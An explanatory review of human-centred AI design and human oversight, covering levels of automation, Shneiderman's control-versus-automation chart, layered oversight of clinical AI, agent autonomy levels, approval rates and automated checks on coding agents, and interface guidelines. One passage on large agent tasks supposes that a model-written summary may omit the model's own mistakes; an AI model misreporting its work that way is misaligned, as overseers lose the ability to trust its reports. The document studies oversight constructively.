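# Human-centred AI design and the human oversight of AI systems in use

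## What human-centred AI and human oversight mean

Human-centred artificial intelligence (HCAI) is an approach to designing AI systems that aims to extend what people can do while keeping them in control of the automation they use. Human oversight is the deliberate, assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening in it to reduce harm. Human-centred AI is mostly the work of designers before a system reaches its users, while hospitals, airlines, employers and regulators are responsible for oversight once it is in use. Researchers in both fields draw on several decades of work on people and machines in control rooms and cockpits, and take much of their vocabulary from it.

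### From usable computers to controllable AI

Human-centred AI grew out of human-centred design, which the international standard ISO 9241-210 describes as a way of developing interactive systems that starts from users' needs and applies findings from ergonomics and usability research. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the field, traces human-centred design to the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when engineers still designed most computers for experts and often gave little thought to other users.

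Researchers in several places began applying human-centred design to AI around 2019 and 2020. Stanford University opened an Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019, and Wei Xu published an early paper on the approach that year. In February 2020 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who had worked on interface design since the 1980s, circulated a draft that gave the approach its main claim. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers can aim for high levels of automation and human control together. Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab held a workshop on the subject that May.

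In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the book that grew out of these papers, Shneiderman (2022) separates two goals of AI research: emulating human behaviour and building useful applications. He thinks both are worthwhile, but he argues that designers go wrong when they apply lessons from emulation to applications and build something that resembles a person for users who wanted something predictable that they could control.

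AI also made the older discipline harder to practise. A lift or a word processor runs on fixed logic, so a designer can learn most of how it behaves by testing it with users before release. Xu contrasts this with AI systems, which produce probabilistic outputs, can change their behaviour as they learn, and can start an action without waiting for a command. A usability test at release is therefore a less reliable guide to how such a system will behave a year later.

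Proponents of human-centred AI disagree about whether an AI system can be a collaborator. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators. Xu allows that an AI system can be both a tool and a collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and the final say. Both leave the final decision to a person, so for oversight their disagreement matters less than how much that person still has to do.

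### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had a scale for dividing control between humans and machines long before anyone spoke of human-centred AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a human operator and a computer might divide the remote control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. Their levels of automation form a single scale running from full human control to full machine control. The original table filled three pages, and later writers mostly quote a condensed version, which Shneiderman reprints.

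At level 1 the computer "offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions". At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it gives the person "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

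The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one for anyone planning oversight, because if the operator is distracted, the machine goes ahead at level 6 instead of doing nothing, as it would at level 5.

A single number on the ten-level scale leaves out how automation varies across the stages of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Software that reads hospital scans can therefore sit near the top of the scale for analysis and near the bottom for choice of action, because a doctor still decides on the treatment.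 The ten levels properly describe the third stage, choosing an action, and *Automation in Aviation*, a review from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, reprints them under the heading of "decision and action selection". Shneiderman reports that Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Levels and stages describe how a person and a machine divide a task. They don't specify who checks the result, what that person looks at, or what they can do about a fault.

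### The layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses those matters. Its twenty authors come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and it grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They wrote it partly because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and they wanted to spell out what such oversight would consist of.

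Their definition treats oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them; a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count. Overseers both monitor the system and intervene in it. Oversight succeeds when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a reviewer present is not enough. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three degrees of success, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to reject bad outputs and accept good ones well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone.

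The framework has two layers. The task layer consists of the job, the AI system, any people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own staff, tools and organisation. Overseers receive information from the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene in the task layer. They then monitor the effects.

Their hypothetical example is software that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The software marks suspect regions, estimates the probability of bleeding and can move urgent-looking scans up the queue. A radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images and decides what to do. Three kinds of oversight apply to this work.

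| Kind | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | The output for one patient, compared with the image, earlier scans and the clinical history | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons | Continuously, during clinical work |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, changes after a software update | Recalibrate or retrain the model, limit its use to certain patients, suspend it | Weekly or monthly, and after an incident |
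| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event reports, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification | At periodic audits, and after a serious incident |

Suppose the software misses a small bleed, but the radiologist sees it on the image and writes a correct report, so the patient gets the right treatment. Real-time oversight has worked, but the radiologist cannot tell from one scan whether this is a stray error or the fortieth of its kind that month. The cause might be drift, a change after deployment in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can make the system less accurate. A new scanner could cause drift, for example. Only someone who reviews many cases will find out whether the error is recurring, and only if radiologists report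 their corrections. Conscientious doctors who correct the software's mistakes without reporting them could go on using a deteriorating product for a long time.

The radiologist in this example is both a user in the task layer and an overseer in the real-time layer. This puts expert judgement where the error appears, but it also means that the software influences the person who checks it. Gaube and colleagues note that a missed finding can falsely reassure a doctor who relies on the software's ranking of urgent cases, and the doctor is usually short of time.

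Compliance oversight is the least clearly defined part of the scheme. The general definition describes compliance officers as monitoring the task in real time, but in the hospital example they work from audits and incident notifications. Systemic and compliance overseers can also order some of the same remedies, such as retraining. They differ more clearly in the standards they apply, since systemic overseers look for patterns of error that could harm future patients, while compliance officers compare the system with regulations, contracts and its approved use.

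All of these people need enough information to recognise a problem and enough power to act on it. An organisation may name someone as responsible without giving them either. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of control, in which a person carries the blame for harm they had no means to prevent.

### Why the leftover work is the hardest

Even an overseer with good information and full authority may be unable to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and flight decks in which computers handled routine control and a human operator stood by for emergencies. She argued that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the role away, but the operator is still left with whatever they could not work out how to automate. These are the hard parts of the job, and the operator now gets less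 practice at them.

Lack of practice makes it harder for operators to take over manual control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent long enough watching screens may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing what follows. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for this, and it demands more skill than usual because the process is probably already behaving abnormally.

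Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments going back to 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, yet it expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Also in 1983, the American National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described the same kind of job, with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

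Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that was impractical. She also proposed that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is beyond control. Perhaps the final irony, for Bainbridge, was that the plants that rarely need manual intervention may need to spend the most on training.

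Bainbridge argued from engineering experience and a modest number of studies, and not all of her argument applies to AI. The half-hour limit concerns rare events on a quiet display, whereas a radiologist with a long queue of scans has too much to look at. The task she called impossible also becomes more feasible when the overseer knows something the software does not, such as why the patient came to hospital. Her point about skill applies to AI much better. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. A radiology department that lets software take the plain cases could deprive its trainees of experience in the same way, and Gaube and colleagues list the erosion of expertise among the unsolved problems of oversight.

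### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of human control often fail to distinguish between what a good design is, whether a system is safe, and how anyone would know once it is in use. Shneiderman separates the responsibilities, tying reliability to technical practices, safety to how managers run an organisation, and trustworthiness to review by independent bodies.

In the hospital, good design lets a radiologist see what the software has flagged and overrule it easily. Designers can test much of this with users before anyone buys the product. Patients' safety also depends on night staffing, training and the speed of the stroke team. A department with a well-designed scan reader may still harm patients because nobody has time to look at the flags, while another may avoid harm with a clumsy one because its doctors are careful and unhurried.

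To know how well it is doing, each department must record the software's output, what the doctors did, and what turned out to be wrong with the patients. Shneiderman's account of Google Flu Trends, a service meant to predict influenza outbreaks, shows why early success doesn't guarantee that a system will keep working. The service's predictions were good at first, but they went wrong after Google's search algorithms and people's search habits changed, and Google withdrew it. Finding the errors required comparing the predictions with the number of people who actually had flu, because inspecting the original design could not have revealed them.

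## The two scales of human control and automation

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation form a single scale, so each step up takes some control away from the person. Shneiderman thinks the assumption that more automation must mean less human control has misled engineers for decades. The American Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its levels for self-driving cars, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does. A manufacturer reading such a list will naturally treat the top level as the goal. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, notes that some enthusiasts for full self-driving leave out the steering wheel and the brake pedal.

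Shneiderman starts with ordinary devices. A programmable thermostat switches the heating on and off without help, yet it gives the householder better control of the temperature. Cruise control does the same for a driver's speed. If automation and control can rise together, the single line must combine two quantities. He therefore charts them separately, with automation increasing along the bottom and human control increasing up the side. He recommends that designers usually aim for the top right corner, where both are high, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks whose circumstances keep changing.

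The thermostat shows that the trade-off between human control and automation is not inevitable. Shneiderman's paper relies on examples rather than experiments, so it does not establish how often designers can avoid the trade-off.

### The four quadrants

Lifts and phone cameras belong in the top right. A lift passenger presses a button, sees it light up and watches the floor display, while software coordinates several cars and keeps the doors shut between floors. Firefighters can override the software. A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, but the photographer chooses the picture and the moment. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the photographer can correct the focus by touching the screen.

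Airbags and pacemakers are in the bottom right, with high automation and low control, because nobody could intervene in time. Shneiderman accepts this provided engineers design such devices with extreme care, test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. Automatic gearboxes are in the same quadrant because engineers understand the task well and it rarely involves anything unexpected.

The top left holds piano playing and bicycle riding. People do these things for the pleasure of getting better at them, so a machine that took over would defeat the purpose.

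Shneiderman puts clocks, mousetraps and land mines in the bottom left. The land mine is an odd fit there because it kills whoever treads on it without any person taking part in the decision, which would put it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. He counts it as low automation, presumably because the mechanism is simple. His horizontal axis seems to measure how much sensing and computing a machine does, whereas the older scale measures who decides. This difference explains part of the conflict between the two schemes. A machine can do a great deal of work while a person makes the decisions, but the machine and the person can't both make most of the decisions. Shneiderman blurs this distinction by writing "automation/autonomy" as if the two were the same.

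### Pain relief in four designs

Shneiderman illustrates the whole chart with one example, a device that gives pain medication to patients who have had surgery, have severe cancer or are in a hospice.

The simplest version is a drip bag that delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. It has little automation and the patient has no control, so it goes in the bottom left. A designer could add sensors and software that vary the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and physical signs. This would move the device to the bottom right. The patient still has no control, and the sensors cannot assess how much pain the patient feels.

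In the top left version, the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose. This lets the person who feels the pain decide when to treat it, but the patient could also take too much. An interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, therefore locks the pump for six to ten minutes between doses and limits the total over one to four hours.

The top right version keeps the trigger and adds machine learning, which uses facts about the patient and the disease to choose a suitable dose. The device explains to patients how it works and why there is a limit. Staff in a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps, deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the audit trails.

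The last step is more complicated than the chart shows. With the trigger alone, the patient determines how much of the drug arrives, within the limits. Once the software chooses the dose, the patient can only ask for it. The patient is probably safer and more comfortable but has less influence over the amount, while the staff in the control centre have gained control that nobody had before. Shneiderman's vertical axis seems to combine the patient's control with the staff's, so a device can score high on human control even when the patient has less than in a simpler design.

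### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks two danger regions at the edges of the chart. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Its designers believed the software could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and pilots received no training in switching to manual override.

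His second case is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board cited it as an example of what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can" without enough thought for the people who will use it. Shneiderman adds that the name Autopilot overstated what the car could do, and that its designers let drivers ignore warnings that told them to watch the road.

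Excessive human control is the opposite fault, in which a design lets people make a deadly mistake that a machine could have prevented. Interlocks are the usual remedy. A pilot can engage a jet's reverse thrusters only when a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and some trains limit the driver's speed on curves. These remedies also have drawbacks. In his 2022 article, Shneiderman asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, which would save many lives but also stop a parent from rushing an injured child to hospital.

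Later writers tend to extend the danger regions over whole quadrants. Xu describes over-automation as high automation with low human control, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also treats that entire quadrant as a problem. On this reading an airbag is a design failure, which Shneiderman plainly did not mean. But the chart cannot be used to distinguish an airbag from MCAS, since both act without human approval. They differ in testing, in reliance on a single sensor, and in whether the people on board knew the system was there and had any use for an override, and the chart has no axis for any of these.

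### Can control survive speed and complexity?

The 737 MAX also casts doubt on how independent the axes are. The cockpit had an override, but pilots who had never heard of the system were in no position to use it, so counting the switches would have overstated their control. The more a machine does, the more a person has to understand, and control will tend to fall as automation rises unless somebody pays for better displays and more training. This doesn't refute Shneiderman, who claims only that good design can achieve both high control and high automation, but it does mean that achieving both is expensive.

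A human factors specialist who reviewed his book saw something similar in the chart. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), the goal is the most automation that still permits the highest level of human supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors an automated process. If automation has to stop where supervision begins to suffer, some trade-off between the two remains at that point.

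Speed is a harder problem for designers, because no display helps a person who has a tenth of a second to respond. Shneiderman answers that people can exercise control on longer timescales than the machine does. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans by the hour, and managers decide on maintenance week by week. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves while staff on Earth choose where they go.

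This works well where the slow decisions govern the fast ones, as they do on Mars. It also works where people can undo the damage. Shneiderman points out that trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars in a few minutes, but market managers with adequate records of the trades can often repair the harm. A manager who studies engine data every week can make next month's flights safer, but can't control a fault that brings down a plane today. When harm is fast and irreversible, the single-scale trade-off between human control and automation seems real, and people have to prevent the harm beforehand by testing the machine and limiting what it may do.

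### Where a design belongs on the chart

Neither axis has units. Shneiderman uses his judgement to place the cars of 1980 at modest automation and high control, the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation and inadequate control, and the cars he hopes for in 2040 at high automation and high control. He ends the paper by calling for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to particular tasks.

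Without them, readers disagree about easy cases. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, puts a word processor with a spell-checker at low automation and low control. Shneiderman, by contrast, cites spell-checking as a feature that designers have built carefully to preserve the user's control, and writers do seem to have a lot of it, since they can ignore every red underline.

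By 2022 Shneiderman was recommending that designers set the degree of control separately for each task. In his driving example, people mostly choose the route and select the speed, while the car can do most of the parking and, in some circumstances, keep to its lane unaided. An approaching ambulance requires full human control, since the driver may have to follow hand signals from the police. He says that a real design would include dozens of such tasks. Each task has its own point on the chart, so a single position for the whole car means very little. This version is more useful to an engineer than the four quadrants, though it is much less simple.

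### Tools or teammates

The chart comes with a view of what computers are. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman (2021) recalls his 1997 public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and direct.

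He refuses to call a computer a teammate for two main reasons. First, people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do, and this is easier with a tool that shows its state and its options. Second, he thinks designers who imagine a partner are liable to give the machine a personality and pretended emotions, and that they build better controls when they imagine a tool. His preferred models are "supertools" and "active appliances", such as surgical devices, remotely operated drones and the control rooms for the Mars rovers.

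Shneiderman names Johnson and colleagues (2014) as his opponents because they described computers as co-active partners. Xu (2025) makes a fuller case for collaboration in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*. An AI system can start actions unprompted, monitor its user's state, and shift work between itself and the user as conditions change. Designers who think only of tools may neglect the two-way exchange of information that collaboration needs. Other supporters add that psychologists already know a good deal about what makes human teams work and could apply it to machines. Xu calls the worry about losing control valid and admits that AI is not yet an effective collaborator.

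Issues in Science and Technology printed two replies to Shneiderman's essay in *Maintaining Control Over AI*, and neither defended the idea of AI as a teammate. One welcomed his demand for evidence and complained that governments were adopting AI strategies with little attention to how they would measure success. In the other, three academics called for "human values first", with designers involving users and other affected people before considering the technology. The magazine published a defence of AI teammates in a separate forum, *AI and Jobs*, in reply to a different article. A former programme manager at the Defense Sciences Office of DARPA, the American military research agency, thought that an AI teammate could help people tackle problems too large for them, but that the field was still "a few groundbreaking ideas short".

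Both camps leave the final decision to a person, so their main substantive difference is over whether a system may start work that nobody requested. If it may, its user has to watch for what it has started as well as check what it was told to do.

### Agents and the return of the single scale

Maes's idea has since become a product. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Such an agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little or no human input between steps. The paper also describes a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do. These users could not anticipate the machine's behaviour, an ability Shneiderman regards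 as essential.

Researchers have responded with new sets of levels. The best developed set, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
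| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, pause the agent, ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or reject certain actions, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

One example compares the levels using the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches for sources, while the agent suggests queries and summarises what the user finds. At level 4, the agent chooses the sources, analyses the data and asks the user to confirm the report's format. The example shows that a developer can vary the user's control without changing what the agent can do.

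Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". By this definition, more autonomy means less user involvement, which puts both back on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles, traces such levels back to Sheridan and Verplank, and calls for stricter governance as the level rises. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it, and change the terms of the collaboration. It combines these into five levels instead of keeping four separate scales, and matches the levels to ranges on the old ten-point list.

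Feng and colleagues still keep a second dimension, however, by distinguishing autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on how much an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts this distinction and treats the two as independent choices for designers. Autonomy here is roughly the reverse of Shneiderman's control axis, and agency partly corresponds to his automation axis. The well-equipped agent that asks for guidance would sit in or near his top right corner. The new levels return to a single scale for who decides, where it was always most plausible, and are compatible with his claim that a powerful machine can still be under a person's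 control.

Measuring an agent's level is still a problem. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes. An agent could fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval, or because it was not good enough to finish alone. The pass rate does not distinguish between these causes, so the measured level can depend on capability, which the scale was supposed to exclude.

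Giving a whole agent one fixed level also raises the problem Shneiderman found with cars, because an agent's actions differ so much in their consequences. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts a workflow in which a model writes an email and saves it as a draft with one in which the model sends it. The model does almost the same work in both, but in the first a person decides whether to send the email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen based on the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

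Asking for more approvals does not necessarily give people more control. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent requests can slow the work and make the reviews worse. Supporting this, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The check works much like the interlocks that Shneiderman recommends against excessive human control, but it is a statistical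 classifier and lets some dangerous commands through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to the measures that Shneiderman wanted. Researchers used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The researchers also counted how many actions the agent took after each instruction, a rough measure of automation. It took about eight when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning. So the trade-off between control and automation does appear in practice, at least in this one product and by the company's own count. But according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users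 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users both let the agent work for longer without approving each step and interrupt it more often. On a single scale, the first change would count as more automation and the second as more human control.

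## Interface rules that keep a user in control

A user can interrupt an agent at the right moment only if the screen shows what the agent is doing and offers a way to change it. Shneiderman's six rules for designing such screens, which he calls the Prometheus Principles, apply to household machines as much as to AI.

### The six principles in a booking agent

A designer could build all six of Shneiderman's principles into an AI agent that is asked, for example, to book three nights in Lisbon, leaving next Friday, for under £600. His examples suggest what each principle is for, though he does not match each one to a particular failure.

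| Principle | Failure it prevents | Feature in the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent interfaces for forming, expressing and revising intent | The machine pursues something the user did not mean | A trip form, always in the same place, shows the dates and budget the agent took from the request. The user sees that it read "next Friday" as the 16th and changes it to the 9th |
| Continuous display of the objects and actions of interest | The user loses track of what has happened and what they can do about it | An itinerary shows the price of each flight and hotel, whether the agent has found, held or bought it, and buttons to change or drop it |
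| Rapid, incremental and reversible actions | One mistake spoils the whole job | The user can swap the hotel without restarting the flight search, and can undo the swap |
| Informative feedback on each user action | The user repeats a command, or wrongly assumes that it worked | When the user cuts the budget to £500, the new limit appears at once beside the bookings that no longer fit |
| Progress indicators | The user cannot tell a working machine from a stuck one | A status line reads "flights held, comparing hotels", and a notice appears if a payment page blocks the agent |
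| Completion reports | The user thinks the job is finished when part of it is missing | A final list gives booking references, the total cost, cancellation deadlines and anything the agent failed to book |

All of this is feasible for a short trip but harder when the agent takes several hundred steps, for example to arrange travel for forty conference speakers. Nobody can follow that many searches and form entries, so the designer has to display a summary. If the model writes the summary, it may omit the model's own mistakes. Progress indicators become vaguer because the number of remaining steps is unpredictable when the agent revises its plan as it goes, although it can still report that it has held 25 of the 40 flights. The feedback principle covers less than it did, since it concerns the user's actions and the agent now does nearly everything. Completion reports matter more, and ideally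 designers would build them from the airlines' and hotels' own confirmations.

Irreversible actions are a different problem, because an undo button can't recover a non-refundable fare. A designer can delay the damage by having the agent hold every booking and pay only after the user approves the itinerary. But holds expire, some fares can't be held, and with forty travellers the agent will have to pay for some tickets before it has settled the rest. Shneiderman says that the consequences and reversibility of mistakes should guide a design, but his six principles offer little help with irreversible actions. His interlocks fit better, since a payment card that declines anything over £600 will work even if the user isn't watching.

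### Microsoft's 18 guidelines and Endsley's 20

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) proposed 18 rules for products with AI features, grouped by when a user is likely to need them. Most of the team worked at Microsoft.

| Phase of use | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| At first | 1. Make clear what the system can do. 2. Make clear how well it can do it |
| During interaction | 3. Time its actions to suit the user's task. 4. Show information relevant to that task. 5. Match social norms. 6. Avoid reinforcing social biases |
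| When the system is wrong | 7–9. Make it easy to call up, dismiss and correct. 10. Ask, or do less, when unsure what the user wants. 11. Make clear why the system did what it did |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Adapt cautiously. 15. Encourage detailed feedback. 16. Show how the user's actions will affect the system's later behaviour. 17. Provide global controls. 18. Announce changes |

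Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators work with automation, focused more on aircraft, vehicles and robots than on consumer products. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum", close to Bainbridge's ironies, in which operators become less ready to take over as a system becomes more reliable. Her 20 guidelines, as Shneiderman summarises them, aim to help people understand autonomous systems, keep complexity down and support situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, list what an operator should know about such a system, including its goals, plans, current status, ability to do its tasks and next actions.

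Under all three sets of rules, people should be able to see what the machine is doing and step in. Microsoft's and Endsley's rules add that people should know how well it does its job. The Prometheus Principles leave this out, so a booking agent could satisfy all six principles without warning its user that it sometimes misreads cancellation terms. Microsoft has no rule about progress or completion, probably because the features its researchers examined, such as autocomplete and song recommendations, finish almost at once.

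Older interface rules and guidelines for AI conflict over consistency. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that AI features break the old rule that an interface should behave predictably, since a search engine gives different people different results and autocomplete may suggest new words after an update. Under their guideline 13, a product should learn from its user, which makes its behaviour change more, and under guideline 14, designers should limit the disruption. An agent that has learned to choose aisle seats saves its user a step, but one that stops showing early flights without telling the user has become harder to predict. A designer can reduce the conflict by keeping the layout fixed and listing learned preferences in the trip form, where the user can delete them.

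Endsley also advises designers to provide automated help for routine tasks rather than for higher-level thinking. Under this guideline, the agent would compare fares and fill in forms while the user planned the trip. Neither of the other sets has such a limit, which rules out much of what companies now sell agents to do. Endsley doesn't expect good interfaces to solve everything, either. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, she says the conundrum will undermine performance and safety in many applications for as long as success depends on human oversight.

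### Do the guidelines help users?

Microsoft, Google and Apple have all published guidelines, but *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its own. Microsoft's team collected 168 recommendations, sorted them into 35 concepts and discarded any that were too specific, not particular to AI, or too vague to design for, such as "build trust". Eleven team members tried the remaining 20 on 13 products and cut the list to 18.

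For the main test, the researchers recruited 49 practitioners through mailing lists at a large software company. Each examined a feature of a familiar product, from a set of 20 popular ones, and looked for ways it followed or broke each guideline. After the team removed duplicates and misreadings, 785 responses remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. The practitioners found examples of nearly every guideline in every type of product. They had the most trouble with the guidelines on social norms and biases. One thought a navigation app could hardly be biased, while another noticed that its walking times assumed a healthy user.

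The test showed that professionals find the rules relevant and mostly clear, but it did not measure whether people do better with products that follow them. The method also favoured rules that had examples in existing products. An early draft included rules about telling the user when to take control and falling back to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and merged both into guideline 10, although an overseer might well consider them the most important rules on the list.

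*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports 18 survey experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,300 ordinary users in all. Each participant read descriptions of two fictional office products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. For some participants the AI in both products worked well, and for others it worked less well. Two experiments failed because the descriptions did not make the difference noticeable. In the other 16, according to *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), participants generally rated the product that followed the guideline as more useful. Many gave greater control as a reason. Those who preferred the other product most often cited privacy and trust.

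These participants judged a description and never used a product, so the surveys measure what people like. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and two had helped to write the guidelines. The quality of the AI substantially changed the effect in only one experiment, on learning from the user's behaviour. A considerate interface may therefore improve people's opinion of a poor system about as much as their opinion of a good one, which could both help and hinder anyone trying to catch the system's errors.

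### When users can edit an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured results as well as opinions. The study gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An AI agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could correct the actions, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants who could correct actions were able to approve each one, comment on it or replace it with their own.

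The agent working alone got the right result 54% of the time, compared with 53% when users could only correct its actions, 47% when they could only edit its plan, and 56% when they could do both. These averages did not differ significantly, but user involvement had opposite effects on different tasks. On the Japan trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not fit the request, and accuracy rose from 6% or less to over 20% when users could correct its actions. The plan for setting an alarm was already perfect, and accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when users could only edit the plan.

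In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Shneiderman's first principle requires that users be able to revise their intent as well as express it, but users who noticed the problem during execution could not go back and change the plan. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan beforehand, and only 10% to 13% succeeded in the groups that could edit it. Some participants asked for an undo button, which the interface would have had if it followed his third principle.

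Even a perfect plan did not reliably predict what the agent would do. Of 717 tasks with a perfect plan, 235 ended in the wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. In the Lisbon example, "book a hotel" would appear with the hotel's name, the dates and the price, and the user could see what an edit would change before the agent acted.

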